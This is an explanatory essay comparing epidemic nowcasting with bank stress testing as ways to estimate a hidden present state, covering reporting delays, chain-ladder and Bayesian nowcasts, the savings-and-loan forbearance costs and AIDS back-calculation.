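# Epidemic nowcasting and bank stress testing as methods for estimating a hidden present state

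## Why the present state can be hidden, and what a delay costs

Epidemic nowcasting estimates how far a disease has spread by today, using data that are still incomplete. A bank stress test calculates the losses a bank would make, and the capital it would have left, under a specified adverse scenario. Both methods face the same difficulty, because nobody can look up how many people are infected today or what a bank's loans are worth today.

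A hidden state is a quantity that exists now but that nobody can observe directly. An indicator is a number people can observe, such as hospital admissions or a bank's reported profit, that depends on the hidden state, usually with delay and error. A nowcast is an estimate of the present value of a quantity whose data are still incomplete. Economic statisticians have the same problem with national output, and more recently so do researchers trying to establish what AI systems can do.

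### An epidemic seen from the hospital

From 13 March 2020 the UK government told people with Covid-19 symptoms to isolate at home, and the health service tested them only if they later needed hospital treatment. A confirmed case therefore reflected an infection from days earlier. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that symptoms took just under five days to appear on average, and that British patients then took about five more days to reach hospital. In almost every setting they studied, the two stages together took at least nine days, not counting any wait for a test result.

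Epidemiologists distinguish incidence, the number of new infections in a period, from prevalence, the share of people infected at a given time. Prevalence can keep rising after incidence starts to fall, because many people who caught the disease earlier still have it. Hospital admissions reflect incidence one or two weeks earlier.

How much the delay matters depends on the doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Pellis and colleagues found that confirmed cases in European countries doubled about every three days (range 2.2 to 4.3) before governments imposed restrictions. Nine days is three doublings, so cases could grow eightfold before an infection from the first day showed up in the count. The count was also far too low. Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv (2022), in *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections*, worked from reported deaths and concluded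 that unreported infections in March 2020 probably outnumbered reported cases by at least ten to one. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the fatality rate they assumed.

### A bank whose borrowers still pay

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. After the Federal Reserve set out to reduce inflation in October 1979, short-term interest rates climbed, peaking at 16.3 per cent on three-month Treasury bills in May 1981, and the old mortgages lost a large part of their value (DeGennaro and Thomson, *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, 1992). Even if a borrower paid on time every month, the loan was worth less, because no buyer would give full price for it when new loans paid so much more.

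A balance sheet shows the loss. On one side are the bank's assets, which are the things it owns and the money others owe it. On the other side are its debts, mostly deposits, and its capital, which is what remains for the owners after subtracting the debts from the assets. Capital is a source of funding that absorbs losses before depositors have to. In *Bank capital and liquidity*, Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) warn against thinking of it as cash the bank has set aside.

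A hypothetical thrift holds $10 million in cash and $90 million in mortgages, which pay 6 per cent a year for ten years and then return the principal. If market rates rise to 8 per cent, the same mortgage payments are worth about $78 million.

| $ million | In the accounts | At what a buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 |
| Mortgages | 90 | 78 |
| Total assets | 100 | 88 |
| Deposits | 94 | 94 |
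| Capital | 6 | −6 |

The middle column gives book values, the values recorded for assets in the accounts. In the right-hand column the thrift is insolvent, meaning that its assets are worth less than its debts, even though it has not missed a payment. Its $10 million in cash is enough to pay every depositor who makes a withdrawal on an ordinary day. The losses will appear in the accounts slowly, as the thrift pays 8 per cent on its deposits, about $7.5 million a year, and collects $5.4 million a year on its mortgages.

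Illiquidity, or a lack of cash, is separate from insolvency. If rates had stayed at 6 per cent and depositors had asked for $15 million on a single morning, the thrift would have been solvent but unable to pay them. Illiquidity becomes visible as soon as a bank misses a payment, while insolvency can stay hidden for years. Each can lead to the other, because doubts about solvency make depositors leave and a bank short of cash has to sell assets at low prices. In a model of UK banks in SUERF's *Beyond the sum of its parts* (2025), about a third of the banks' default risk comes from amplification effects, which include the way banks and their creditors respond to stress.

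### Where the error gets in

Better record-keeping cannot reveal some events because they have not yet produced a signal to record. A person who caught a virus yesterday feels well, and a company that has just lost its largest customer may keep up its loan payments for months.

Other events have produced a signal that has not yet arrived, as when a patient is in hospital but the record has not reached the national database. *Nowcast-It* (2025) gives reporting delays of several days for influenza and Ebola, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, and few reports arrive at weekends. Data for the most recent days are always the least complete, so the curve falls at its right-hand end even while an epidemic is growing. Statisticians call this absence of recent, still unreported events right truncation. According to *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*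 (2026), most of those who could correct for it still show the raw figures or leave out the most recent part of the series.

Even a complete and timely count can cover an unrepresentative group of people. Laboratory results for norovirus in England, the data behind *An application of nowcasting methods*, come disproportionately from health and social care settings. The British testing rule of March 2020 likewise selected people ill enough for hospital. Banks have a similar problem. Bonds that trade every day have a visible price but a loan to a local builder does not, so the assets whose value anyone can check may be a poor guide to the rest. The selection can also change over time. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) stress in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* that policy affects the measurements as well as the disease, so a fall in reported cases may only mean that fewer people qualify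 for a test.

Figures also change after publication. Memon and colleagues compared the first counts of influenza-like illness in several Latin American countries with the final ones, and in some countries the counts kept changing for weeks. Missing reports make a recent count too low, but a correction can raise or lower it.

The remaining source of error is a recording rule that delays recognition. The thrifts recorded their mortgages at historical cost, so their accounts showed them as solvent even though anyone could have calculated the loss from interest rates. Under the rules that Farag and colleagues described in 2013, banks made provisions only for losses already incurred by the end of the period. Reischauer (1992), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told a Senate committee that many thrifts that appeared solvent by book value might still need the government to step in.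 Unlike an incubation period, this kind of delay comes from a rule that people chose and could change.

A single number can contain all these errors, and correcting one does not correct the others. Even if every hospital reported its admissions within the hour, those admissions would still reflect infections from ten days earlier.

### The arithmetic of an old figure

Suppose infections grow at a constant rate *r* per day, so that incidence on day *t* is

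$$I(t) = I(0)\,e^{rt}.$$

The doubling time *D* is the time at which the exponential factor equals 2, which gives D = ln 2 / r. Written in terms of *D*, the same growth is I(t) = I(0) · 2^(t/D). A figure that is *L* days old shows I(t − L), and the ratio of the present value to the old one is

$$\frac{I(t)}{I(t-L)} = 2^{L/D}.$$

The ratio of the present value to an old figure depends on how many times infections have doubled during the delay, not on the starting level. If a figure is 20 days old and infections double every 5 days, they have doubled four times since, and the present value is 16 times the figure. If the reported figure is 1,000 new infections a day, the present value is 16,000 a day.

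*D* is itself an estimate and appears in an exponent, so the factor is sensitive to errors in it. Below are the factors for the same 20-day delay under other doubling times.

| Doubling time (days) | Factor after 20 days |
|---|---|
| 3 | 102 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 |

A one-day error in *D* changes the factor from 16 to 10 or 32. The estimate is further off when the epidemic grows slightly faster than expected than when it grows slightly slower. With a delay of 5 days, the same error would hardly matter, because the factor would lie between 1.8 and 2.4. A shorter delay therefore makes the correction both smaller and less sensitive to errors in *D*.

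The formula treats the delay as a single number, but real delays vary from person to person. If half of all patients reach hospital after 5 days and half after 15, the mean delay is 10 days, and with a doubling time of 5 days the formula gives a factor of 4. The correct factor is 3.2, because recent infections are more numerous in a growing epidemic, so patients with the shorter delay make up most of today's admissions. The formula also assumes steady growth up to today. Once infections are falling, an old figure overstates the present level.

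Estimates of *D* have been wrong in practice. In mid-March 2020 SAGE, the committee of scientists advising the British government, agreed on a doubling time of 5 to 6 days, based largely on early data from China. With a nine-day delay, that implies a factor of about 3. At the three-day doubling time that Pellis and colleagues presented to the government's modelling group on 20 March, the factor is 8. SAGE revised its estimate quickly. It helped Pellis and colleagues that a constant rate of under-reporting doesn't change the doubling time: if every country finds a tenth of its cases, that tenth doubles as fast as the whole. Right truncation is more dangerous because the newest days are missing the largest share of their cases. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* (2025) points out that naive estimates of growth from such data probably understate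 how serious an outbreak is, which adds an error in *D* to the error from *L*.

The delay also makes it hard for a government to tell whether a measure is working. When the UK introduced self-isolation on 13 March, confirmed cases stayed on their earlier exponential path for about nine days, so nobody could see from the data during that time whether the measure was having an effect. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates an outbreak in which restrictions respond to the measured number of cases. With a measurement delay of 2 days instead of 14, cumulative cases were 80 per cent lower and restrictions were on average slightly lighter. The two simulated runs used different rules for setting restrictions, so the 80 per cent reduction shows what fast data make possible under a well-tuned policy.

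The UK's public Covid inquiry cited modelling that estimated a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, as RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) reports. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week, so such a large number is not surprising. Not all of those deaths can be attributed to poor data. The inquiry found that scientists did not know how widely the virus was spreading when containment failed. It also found, according to Pym's *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* (2025), that the chief medical officer did not want the UK to be the first country to give up containment.

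### Why a hidden insolvency costs money

When a bank's losses are discovered late, the harm comes from what the bank did in the meantime. The losses themselves do not double every five days. If the bank did nothing but hold the mortgages in the example, a supervisor who looked a year late might find a hole of about the same size as the original $6 million.

Suppose the insolvent thrift can invest in a property venture that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $14 million. The venture loses $2 million on average, so a healthy bank would avoid it, but it is attractive to this thrift's owners. If the government closes the thrift today, they get nothing and the deposit insurer covers the $6 million shortfall. If the venture succeeds, the thrift has $4 million in capital, which belongs to them. If it fails, the shortfall grows to $20 million and they still get nothing. The venture therefore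 gives the owners an expected gain of $2 million and raises the insurer's expected cost from $6 million to $10 million. Depositors have no reason to object because they are insured either way, so the thrift can keep borrowing even though its capital is gone.

Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab*, describe this incentive among the thrifts. They also describe how insolvent thrifts bid up deposit rates to attract money, which reduced the profits of the sound thrifts, which the same fund insured.

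The regulators waited because the insurance fund lacked the money to close so many institutions, and a fall in interest rates would restore the value of the mortgages. They lowered the required capital from 5 to 3 per cent of assets and relaxed the accounting rules. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, followed a sample of 222 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982. It noted that interest rates then fell, the economy recovered and, towards the end of the period, most of the industry made profits. Even so, only 65 of the 222 thrifts had regained solvency on their books by September 1986.

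Researchers dispute how much the delay cost. The Congressional Budget Office examined 1,130 failed thrifts, which had been insolvent by their own accounts for an average of 38 months before the government dealt with them. It estimated the cost at $127 billion, compared with $61 billion had the government acted at once, according to *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study. DeGennaro and Thomson objected that a sample of failures omits the thrifts that recovered, where any benefit of waiting would appear. According to the letter, allowing for those thrifts lowers the estimate by only $1.5 billion. DeGennaro and Thomson followed 952 thrifts that had missed their capital standards at the end of 1979, whether or not they later failed, and still found that delay more than doubled the cost. In dollars their gap was much smaller, $6 billion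 to $12 billion by Kane and Yu's account. Benston and Carhill concluded instead that waiting had benefited taxpayers, because many troubled thrifts had not gambled.

The evidence that waiting was expensive seems stronger than the evidence for any particular dollar figure. None of the figures separates losses due to gambling from losses due to the fall in property prices in the late 1980s, which would have hurt cautious thrifts too.

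### The kinds of correction

When reports are late, statisticians can estimate how many are still to come using a table called the reporting triangle. When the signal itself lags behind the event, they can use the delay to work back from deaths or diagnoses to the infections that caused them. They can sometimes find an earlier signal, such as traces of a virus in sewage. When the people being observed do not represent the population, researchers can test a random sample. When a recording rule hides a loss, accountants and supervisors can revalue the assets, for example at market prices. Supervisors can also test a bank against a scenario to see whether its capital would survive a specified shock, even if the exact value of that capital today is uncertain.

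## Filling in reports that have not yet arrived

A patient who enters hospital on Friday may appear in the national database that same day or several weeks later, so counts for the most recent days are incomplete. This is called right truncation. If hospitals and health offices work at a steady pace, data from earlier days show what share of events is usually reported after each delay, and epidemiologists can use that share to estimate how many reports are still to come. They borrowed this approach, the chain-ladder method, from insurers, who must set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has claimed for yet.

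### The reporting triangle and the chain ladder

The data go into a table with one row for each day events happened and one column for each reporting delay. In this invented example, every report arrives within two days, and today is Friday.

| Day of event | Reported same day | One day later | Two days later | Seen by Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 26 | 19 | 15 | 60 |
| Tuesday | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
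| Wednesday | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| Thursday | 48 | 42 | ? | 90 |
| Friday | 60 | ? | ? | 60 |

The table is called a reporting triangle because the known cells taper towards the bottom, leaving the unknown ones in the lower right corner. Someone who looked only at the last column would see a fall from 100 to 90 to 60.

The chain ladder first estimates the delay distribution, comparing neighbouring delays only on days for which both are known. For Monday to Thursday, 144 reports had arrived by the end of the same day and 270 by the end of the next, so the count grew by a factor of 1.875. For Monday to Wednesday, it grew from 180 after one day to 240 after two, a factor of 1.333. A one-day-old count is therefore 1/1.333, or 75 per cent, of the final number, and a same-day count is 75/1.875, or 40 per cent.

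Each partial count is then divided by the share expected so far. If N(t,T) is the number of events on day *t* reported by today, *T*, and F(d) is the share reported within *d* days, the estimate is

$$\hat N(t) = \frac{N(t,T)}{F(T-t)}.$$

| Day of event | Seen so far | Share expected so far | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Thursday | 90 | 75% | 120 |
| Friday | 60 | 40% | 150 |

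The apparent fall is a rise of about half in two days. (The 100 per cent means every report that will ever arrive; finding infections that nobody reports takes random sampling.)

The estimate of 150 assumes that 40 per cent of Friday's events were reported the same day. If a laboratory was short of staff and that share fell to 30 per cent, the correct figure would be 60/0.30 = 200, but the chain ladder would still give 150. Friday's 60 reports are equally compatible with both totals, and no one can tell which is right until more reports arrive.

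A single figure of 150 also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* introduces baselinenowcast, a software package that estimates this uncertainty from past errors. The package repeats the calculation for earlier dates, using only the reports available at the time, and compares the results with what later arrived. It uses these errors to fit a probability distribution for the missing reports, separately for each number of days back, and then adds the reports already received, so the nowcast can never fall below the known count.

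### Why delays measured during growth come out too short

Calculating the delay shares from every report in the triangle overstates the share that arrives on the same day. The columns add up to 204, 126 and 60, which gives a same-day share of 52 per cent, when the correct share is 40 per cent. With the shares calculated this way, the estimates for the three days become 100, 106 and 115, and most of the rise disappears.

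The shortcut goes wrong because Friday's events can contribute only same-day reports. The slow ones are missing from the sample precisely because they are slow. In a stable epidemic a longer history dilutes the problem, since the incomplete days become a small part of the data. During growth it persists, because the newest days always hold the most events. If events grow at a constant rate *r* and the true share with delay *d* is p(d), then in a long series the shortcut gives shares proportional to

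$$p(d)\,e^{-rd}.$$

When cases grow by 25 per cent a day, the same-day share is estimated at 48 per cent, no matter how many weeks of data are used. The error makes a growing outbreak look smaller than it is, when an underestimate does the most harm. The chain ladder avoids this error by excluding each day from any comparison for which it is too recent.

### Delays that change during an outbreak

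The Bayesian version treats the size of the epidemic and the delays as two unknowns and estimates them together. Let n(t,d) be the number of events on day *t* reported after *d* days, λ(t) the expected number of events on day *t*, and p(t,d) the probability that an event on that day takes *d* days to be reported. Then

$$n(t,d) \sim \text{Poisson}\big(\lambda(t) \times p(t,d)\big).$$

The Poisson distribution describes how much a count varies by chance around its expected value. The analyst states in advance which values of λ and *p* are plausible, and the observed cells of the triangle narrow them down. nfidd's *Nowcasting with an unknown reporting delay*, a session from an online course, explains that estimating λ and *p* together accounts for uncertainty about the delays, which a nowcast ignores if it treats them as known. In the course's model, λ(t) follows a random walk, so each day's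 value differs from the previous day's only by random noise. This steadies the estimate when there are few reports, but may work poorly when an epidemic is changing fast.

Because *p* carries the index *t*, the delays can change, and in the German *E. coli* outbreak of 2011 they did. Contaminated sprouts caused 855 cases of haemolytic-uremic syndrome (HUS), a severe complication. On 23 May the authorities asked local and state health offices to pass on suspected cases directly, without the usual quality checks, and delays dropped. Höhle and an der Heiden, in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, described the change with a hazard h(t,d), the probability that a report arrives after exactly *d* days given that it has not arrived sooner:

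$$\text{logit}\,h(t,d) = \gamma_d + \eta\,W(t,d).$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. Each delay has its own baseline γ. *W* is 1 if the report would arrive on or after 23 May and 0 if before, so η measures the effect of the request. In the Friday example, the same-day hazard is 40 per cent and the next-day hazard is 58 per cent (35 of the remaining 60). If a request doubled the odds, the hazards would rise to 57 and 74 per cent, and the cumulative shares would rise from 40 and 75 per cent to 57 and 89. Because one parameter shifts the whole distribution, analysts don't have to re-estimate the hazard for every delay from a few new cases. *W* depends on the date of the report, so a patient admitted on 20 May has the old hazards for three days and the new ones from 23 May.

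Höhle and an der Heiden retrospectively tested several procedures for each day from 2 June to 4 July, on admissions 3 to 12 days old. They left out the newest days, where chance dominated. The model with the 23 May change scored 1.39, where lower is better. A Bayesian model that corrected for truncation but kept the delays constant scored 1.77, and one that ignored truncation scored 1.79. The older method, which divides by the expected share and puts a normal distribution around the result, scored 15.23. It scored badly partly because zero divided by any share is zero, so on days without reports it estimated exactly zero with no uncertainty.

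The near tie between 1.77 and 1.79 was luck, because ignoring truncation makes delays look too short and the real delays happened to be getting shorter. When Höhle and an der Heiden simulated the same outbreak with constant delays, the model that corrected for truncation was better throughout. The best model also smoothed the epidemic curve, so the 23 May term explains only part of its advantage. Early in the outbreak, its estimates were too high and it did no better than the other models.

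### Scoring a nowcast

A nowcast has to be close to the truth and honest about its uncertainty. The usual measure of both is the weighted interval score (WIS). For a prediction interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the final value *y* with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The score charges for width and adds a penalty if the truth falls outside, which is steeper for an interval that claimed more certainty. The WIS combines *N* such intervals with the error of the median *m*:

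$$WIS = \frac{1}{2N+1}\left(|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\alpha_k\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The Friday estimate of 150 could be given with a single 50 per cent interval that is either narrow, from 140 to 160, or wide, from 110 to 190. If the true value turns out to be 200, the weighted interval score (WIS) is 47 for the narrow interval and 37 for the wide one, which is better because lower scores are better. If the true value is 150, the narrow interval scores 3 and the wide one 13. For a single number with no interval, the WIS equals the absolute error.

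Officials often most want to know whether a nowcast got the trend right, which the WIS does not measure directly. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* (Rieger, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting how often the estimate and the final data move in the same direction, excluding changes so small that noise could reverse them.

### Eight models in real time

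Most published tests of nowcasting are retrospective, so the analysts do not face the unexpected problems that arise in real time. In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) tested nowcasts in real time and registered the evaluation criteria when the study began. Eight teams produced nowcasts every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, each covering the current day and the 28 days before it. Six of the teams were academic, one was from the Robert Koch Institute (the national public health agency), and one was from the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

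The nowcasts estimated how many people per 100,000 had tested positive in a seven-day period and were at some point hospitalised. German governments had tied restrictions to this figure, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9. It was hard to estimate because officials counted patients under the date on which their positive test was registered, so the delay included both the time until the patient went into hospital and the time until someone reported the admission. Officials knew of 50 to 60 per cent of the eventual hospitalisations on the day itself, and about 85 per cent after 14 days. After 70 days the figures still had more than 3 per cent to rise.

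The thresholds were applied to the first published value without correcting for late reports. That value was more than 75 per cent complete in Bremen but less than 50 per cent complete in Saxony. Once all reports had arrived, a first value of 3 would therefore have risen to less than 4 in Bremen but to more than 6, the next threshold, in Saxony.

Pooled over all 29 days, most models cut the error of the uncorrected figures, measured by the WIS, by roughly 80 per cent. A team from Ilmenau, whose model also used the number of confirmed cases, achieved about 90 per cent. But almost all the prediction intervals were too narrow, and some models' intervals for values 28 days old rarely contained the final figure. Most teams had assumed that no reports would arrive after about 40 days, while Ilmenau allowed 84. Reports did arrive after 40 days, so those teams' nowcasts were slightly too low, and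 their intervals were too narrow to cover the error.

The mean ensemble, a plain average of the eight models' predictions, gave the best nowcasts for the most recent days. It was also the most consistently available, since almost every individual model failed on some day for technical reasons. But averaging can't remove an error that most of the models share, and this ensemble inherited the assumption about 40 days.

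Ilmenau's lead is weaker evidence for its approach than it looks. Wolffram and colleagues had treated the data available on 8 August 2022 as the truth, so late reports had 259 days to arrive for the first day of the study but only 100 for the last. When they counted only reports that arrived within 40 days and shortened the Ilmenau model's maximum delay to match, the model performed much like the others, and the ensembles clearly performed best. The model seems to have overestimated the number of reports arriving within its maximum delay and missed those arriving later, two errors that roughly cancelled out.

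In *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, Ribeiro Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025) multiplied each model's predicted additions by a factor fitted to its own past errors. This improved the scores of almost all models and the share of final values inside their prediction intervals. But every corrected model scored worse than the plain average of the uncorrected ones. Giving more weight to models with a good record improved that average slightly at best, and some of the more elaborate weighting schemes made it worse.

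### How far a simple method goes

One of the eight models, from Karlsruhe, was a chain ladder that estimated its uncertainty from past errors, and it became the basis of the baselinenowcast package. While checking the package against this model, the developers found a programming error in the Karlsruhe code that had distorted its intervals. Fixing the error improved the national score by 12 per cent. On the German data, the package's 95 per cent intervals contained 96 per cent of the final values, and its 50 per cent intervals contained 55 per cent. This coverage is far better than most of the original teams achieved, although the test was retrospective, used a cleaned version of the triangle and ignored reports delayed by more than 40 days.

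The German scores depended on how the delays were estimated. Doubling the history used improved the scores by 6 per cent, and halving it worsened them by 8 per cent. Applying the national delays to every age group worsened them by 14 per cent on average, and more than doubled the error for children under five, because their reports arrived faster than other people's. Treating each weekday separately improved the score by 7 per cent.

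That last refinement raised the error by at least a quarter for norovirus in England. To get data from enough Sundays, the method had to use older records, from a time when reporting delays were different.

*An application of nowcasting methods* had already compared several approaches on the same English data for every week of winter 2023/24. About a fifth of each week's cases were still missing when the week ended on Sunday.

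| Method | Uses the partial counts | Daily WIS | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's counts repeated | No | 7.73 | 7.73 |
| Time-series forecast | No | 4.57 | 7.18 |
| epinowcast (Bayesian) | Yes | 3.03 | 4.07 |
| Generalised additive model | Yes | 2.29 | 3.39 |
| Average of the forecast and the two nowcasts | In part | 2.64 | 3.80 |

The additive model fits a smooth surface to the reporting triangle, with adjustments for weekdays, and extends it into the empty corner, where reports have not yet arrived. It ran in 10 seconds, while epinowcast took 10 minutes. Both did much better than the methods that discarded the incomplete week. Adding symptom reports from an online health service made the forecast worse. The base version of baselinenowcast, later tested on the same data, did nearly as well as epinowcast. Epinowcast's error was 11 per cent lower than baselinenowcast's,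 and the additive model's was 35 per cent lower than baselinenowcast's. Simple methods may do unusually well here because norovirus reporting delays are short and varied little over the winter.

### When the reporting itself changes

Dividing the newest count by a small reporting share magnifies any error in that count. At a same-day share of 40 per cent, each report missing because an office is closed lowers the estimate by 2.5 events.

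In the week ending 14 January 2024, English laboratories initially reported unusually few norovirus cases, and both nowcasting models produced estimates well below the final figures. The time-series forecast was unaffected because it did not use that week's counts. Averaging it with the nowcasts reduced the error that week but made estimates somewhat less accurate in ordinary weeks.

In Saxony in November 2021, the epidemic itself slowed reporting. Hospitals were overwhelmed and staff fell behind, so the nowcasts were too low when the pressure was greatest. Wolffram and colleagues knew of the problem and put a warning on their website, which no model could have produced from the counts alone. After the Easter weekend of 2022, the national nowcast was far too low, again because reports were late. A day later, one team's model gave an enormous interval for Lower Saxony, apparently because the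 delays were shifting. This distorted the ensemble that took the mean of the models, but not the one that took the median.

Nowcasts can also overestimate hospitalisations. In January 2022 Bremen deleted a batch of hospitalisations, presumably entered by mistake, and nowcasts from the days before were too high. A method that only adds missing reports cannot account for deletions. The Ilmenau model assumed that a constant share of confirmed cases would end up in hospital, so its estimates were also too high that month, when the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta.

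While a laboratory has a backlog of results, recent counts are too low. When it uploads the backlog all on one day, those results enter the triangle with very long delays, and a chain ladder fitted to that triangle will predict too many late reports in future. The norovirus researchers counted only reports that arrived within 50 days, partly to exclude old results uploaded in error.

When reporting has changed permanently, analysts can drop the old data. Höhle and an der Heiden found that estimating delays from only the last 25 days slightly improved their Bayesian models. A shorter window adapts faster but contains fewer cases, which can make estimates worse, as the German results with half the history show. If the date of the change is known, as with the change on 23 May 2011, adding a term for it to the model makes better use of the data.

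Some reports cannot be placed in the triangle because nobody recorded when the event happened. Of 827 confirmed HUS cases in the 2011 outbreak, only 658 had a recorded date of hospitalisation, although such patients nearly always go to hospital. Even a perfect nowcast of the dated cases would have undercounted admissions by about a fifth. Multiplying by 827/658 corrects the total, but corrects the trend only if the share of cases with missing dates is constant throughout the outbreak. If hospitals omit the date more often when they are busy, the peak will still look too low.

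## Reconstructing past infections from later diagnoses and deaths

Once the reports are complete, epidemiologists can use the usual delay between infection and diagnosis or death to estimate when the infections happened. They developed this method, called back-calculation, for AIDS, which without treatment appears a median of about ten years after HIV infection.

### The convolution equation

Let I(s) be the number of people who become infected in period *s*, and f(d) the share of them who receive a diagnosis *d* periods later. Diagnoses in period *t* are then

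$$D(t) = \sum_{s \le t} I(s)\,f(t-s).$$

This kind of sum, called a convolution, combines people infected at different times into a single count. Suppose half of all patients are diagnosed after one week and half after two, and that 60 people become infected in week 1, 100 in week 2 and nobody afterwards. There will be 30 diagnoses in week 2, 80 in week 3 and 50 in week 4. Back-calculation, or deconvolution, estimates the 60 and 100 infections from the 30, 80 and 50 diagnoses.

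### A minimum size for the AIDS epidemic

Brookmeyer and Gail published the method for AIDS in 1986, in a paper they called an estimate of the epidemic's minimum size, and developed it further in 1988. Early versions assumed a constant infection rate within each of a few long intervals and fitted the rates to the reported AIDS cases.

The estimate is a minimum because every AIDS case requires an earlier infection, but few of the latest infections have produced cases yet. If doctors have diagnosed 100,000 cases, and 20 per cent of the people infected so far should have fallen ill by now, then about 500,000 people must have caught the virus. Anyone infected in the last year is additional to that number. The accuracy of the minimum depends on the incubation distribution. If 25 per cent should have fallen ill by now, the same cases imply 400,000 infections.

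Brookmeyer and Damiano projected 287,100 American AIDS cases by the end of 1992 if nobody caught HIV after 1 July 1987, and 330,600 if infections continued at a constant rate. Five and a half years of new infections raised the projected total by only 15 per cent. This makes AIDS cases easier to project a few years ahead, but it also means that they contain very little information about recent infections.

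*HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* describes analyses that the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) gathered in 1990. In one of them, an analyst named Hay calculated that about 10,000 adults and adolescents had caught HIV from 1986 through 1988. Data on military personnel suggested many more infections, so for its projections CDC used an alternative in which Hay simply assumed 50,000. Estimates of the total number of Americans living with HIV ranged from 650,000 to 1.4 million.

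### Why inversion magnifies noise

In the two-week example, the equation can be rearranged to give each week's infections from the diagnoses and the week before:

$$I(t-1) = 2D(t) - I(t-2).$$

If 100 people become infected every week, there should be 100 diagnoses every week. Suppose that by chance there are 110 in one week and 100 in all the others. The formula gives 120 infections for the week before the blip, then 80, and keeps alternating between the two indefinitely. This implausible curve fits the diagnoses exactly. Infections that really alternated between 120 and 80 would also produce 100 diagnoses a week, because the delay averages each high week with a low one. The counts after the blip therefore aren't enough to tell steady infections from alternating ones.

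Analysts therefore add an assumption that infections change smoothly. A common way is to choose the curve that minimises

$$-\log L(I) + \lambda \sum_s \big[I(s+1) - 2I(s) + I(s-1)\big]^2,$$

where *L* is the likelihood, the probability of the observed diagnoses given that infection curve. The second term penalises bends. With λ = 0 the oscillations return, and with a very large λ the curve becomes a straight line. The penalty also flattens real jumps, such as the drop after a lockdown.

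Richardson-Lucy deconvolution, a method from optics for sharpening blurred images, approaches the answer in steps. It starts with a guess, calculates the diagnoses E(t) that the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess by the ratio of observed to expected diagnoses:

$$I_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{I_{\text{old}}(s)}{q(s)} \sum_t f(t-s)\,\frac{D(t)}{E(t)}.$$

Here q(s) is the probability that an infection in period *s* leads to a diagnosis within the period the data cover. For the counts of 30, 80 and 50, every diagnosis is in the data, so q is 1. A first guess of 80 infections in each week would produce 40, 80 and 40 diagnoses. The first adjustment changes the guess to 70 and 90, the second to 65 and 95, and the third to 62.5 and 97.5. Further adjustments bring it closer to 60 and 100. The adjustments can never make an estimate negative.

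Statisticians arrived at the same steps through the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, as *Reconstructing COVID-19 incidences from positive RT-PCR tests by deconvolution* explains. Each round divides the diagnoses among the possible infection dates according to the current guess, then adds them up by date to make the next guess. With noisy data, too many rounds bring the false oscillations back, so analysts stop early or smooth the estimates. In their 1991 work on AIDS, Becker, Watson and Carlin averaged each estimate with its neighbours after every round.

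*Reconstructing influenza incidence by deconvolution of daily mortality time series* (Goldstein, Dushoff and colleagues, 2009) applied Richardson-Lucy deconvolution to deaths from the 1918 influenza in Philadelphia and New York State. It found that infections in Philadelphia were already falling shortly before the official control measures began. Deaths lag too far behind infections for the death curve to show this timing directly.

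### When several incubation periods fit equally well

More cases would reduce the effect of noise, but not the effect of uncertainty about *f*. If AIDS diagnoses double every year and everyone falls ill exactly 8 years after infection, infections today must be 2⁸ = 256 times today's diagnoses. If the delay is 10 years instead, they must be 1,024 times today's diagnoses. Both delays reproduce the diagnosis curve exactly, so a good fit gives no reason to prefer either.

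The real epidemic did not grow so regularly, but reconstructing it posed much the same problem. In *Uncertainty About the Incubation Period of AIDS and its Impact on Backcalculation*, Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell (1992) estimated substantially different incubation distributions from three groups of patients, then used each to reconstruct American HIV infections. The resulting infection curves were very different but fitted the reported AIDS counts equally well. The researchers doubted that anyone could put meaningful error bounds on such estimates, and thought the method might be too unreliable to use without other data on HIV.

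Treatment made past infections harder to estimate. The drug zidovudine delayed the onset of AIDS, so after 1987 the same number of infections produced fewer cases each year. An analyst who kept the old incubation distribution would underestimate how many people had caught HIV in earlier years. For the CDC workshop, Brookmeyer let the distribution change from July 1987. He divided the incubation period into two stages, before and after a patient's CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys, became depleted. Drawing on clinical trials, he assumed that therapy cut the risk of progressing through either stage by 65 per cent. His model fitted the recent AIDS counts well if 10 per cent of people in the first stage and 50 per cent in the second had started treatment. Treatment could therefore explain the slowdown in AIDS cases, but a fall in infections some years earlier could also have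 produced it.

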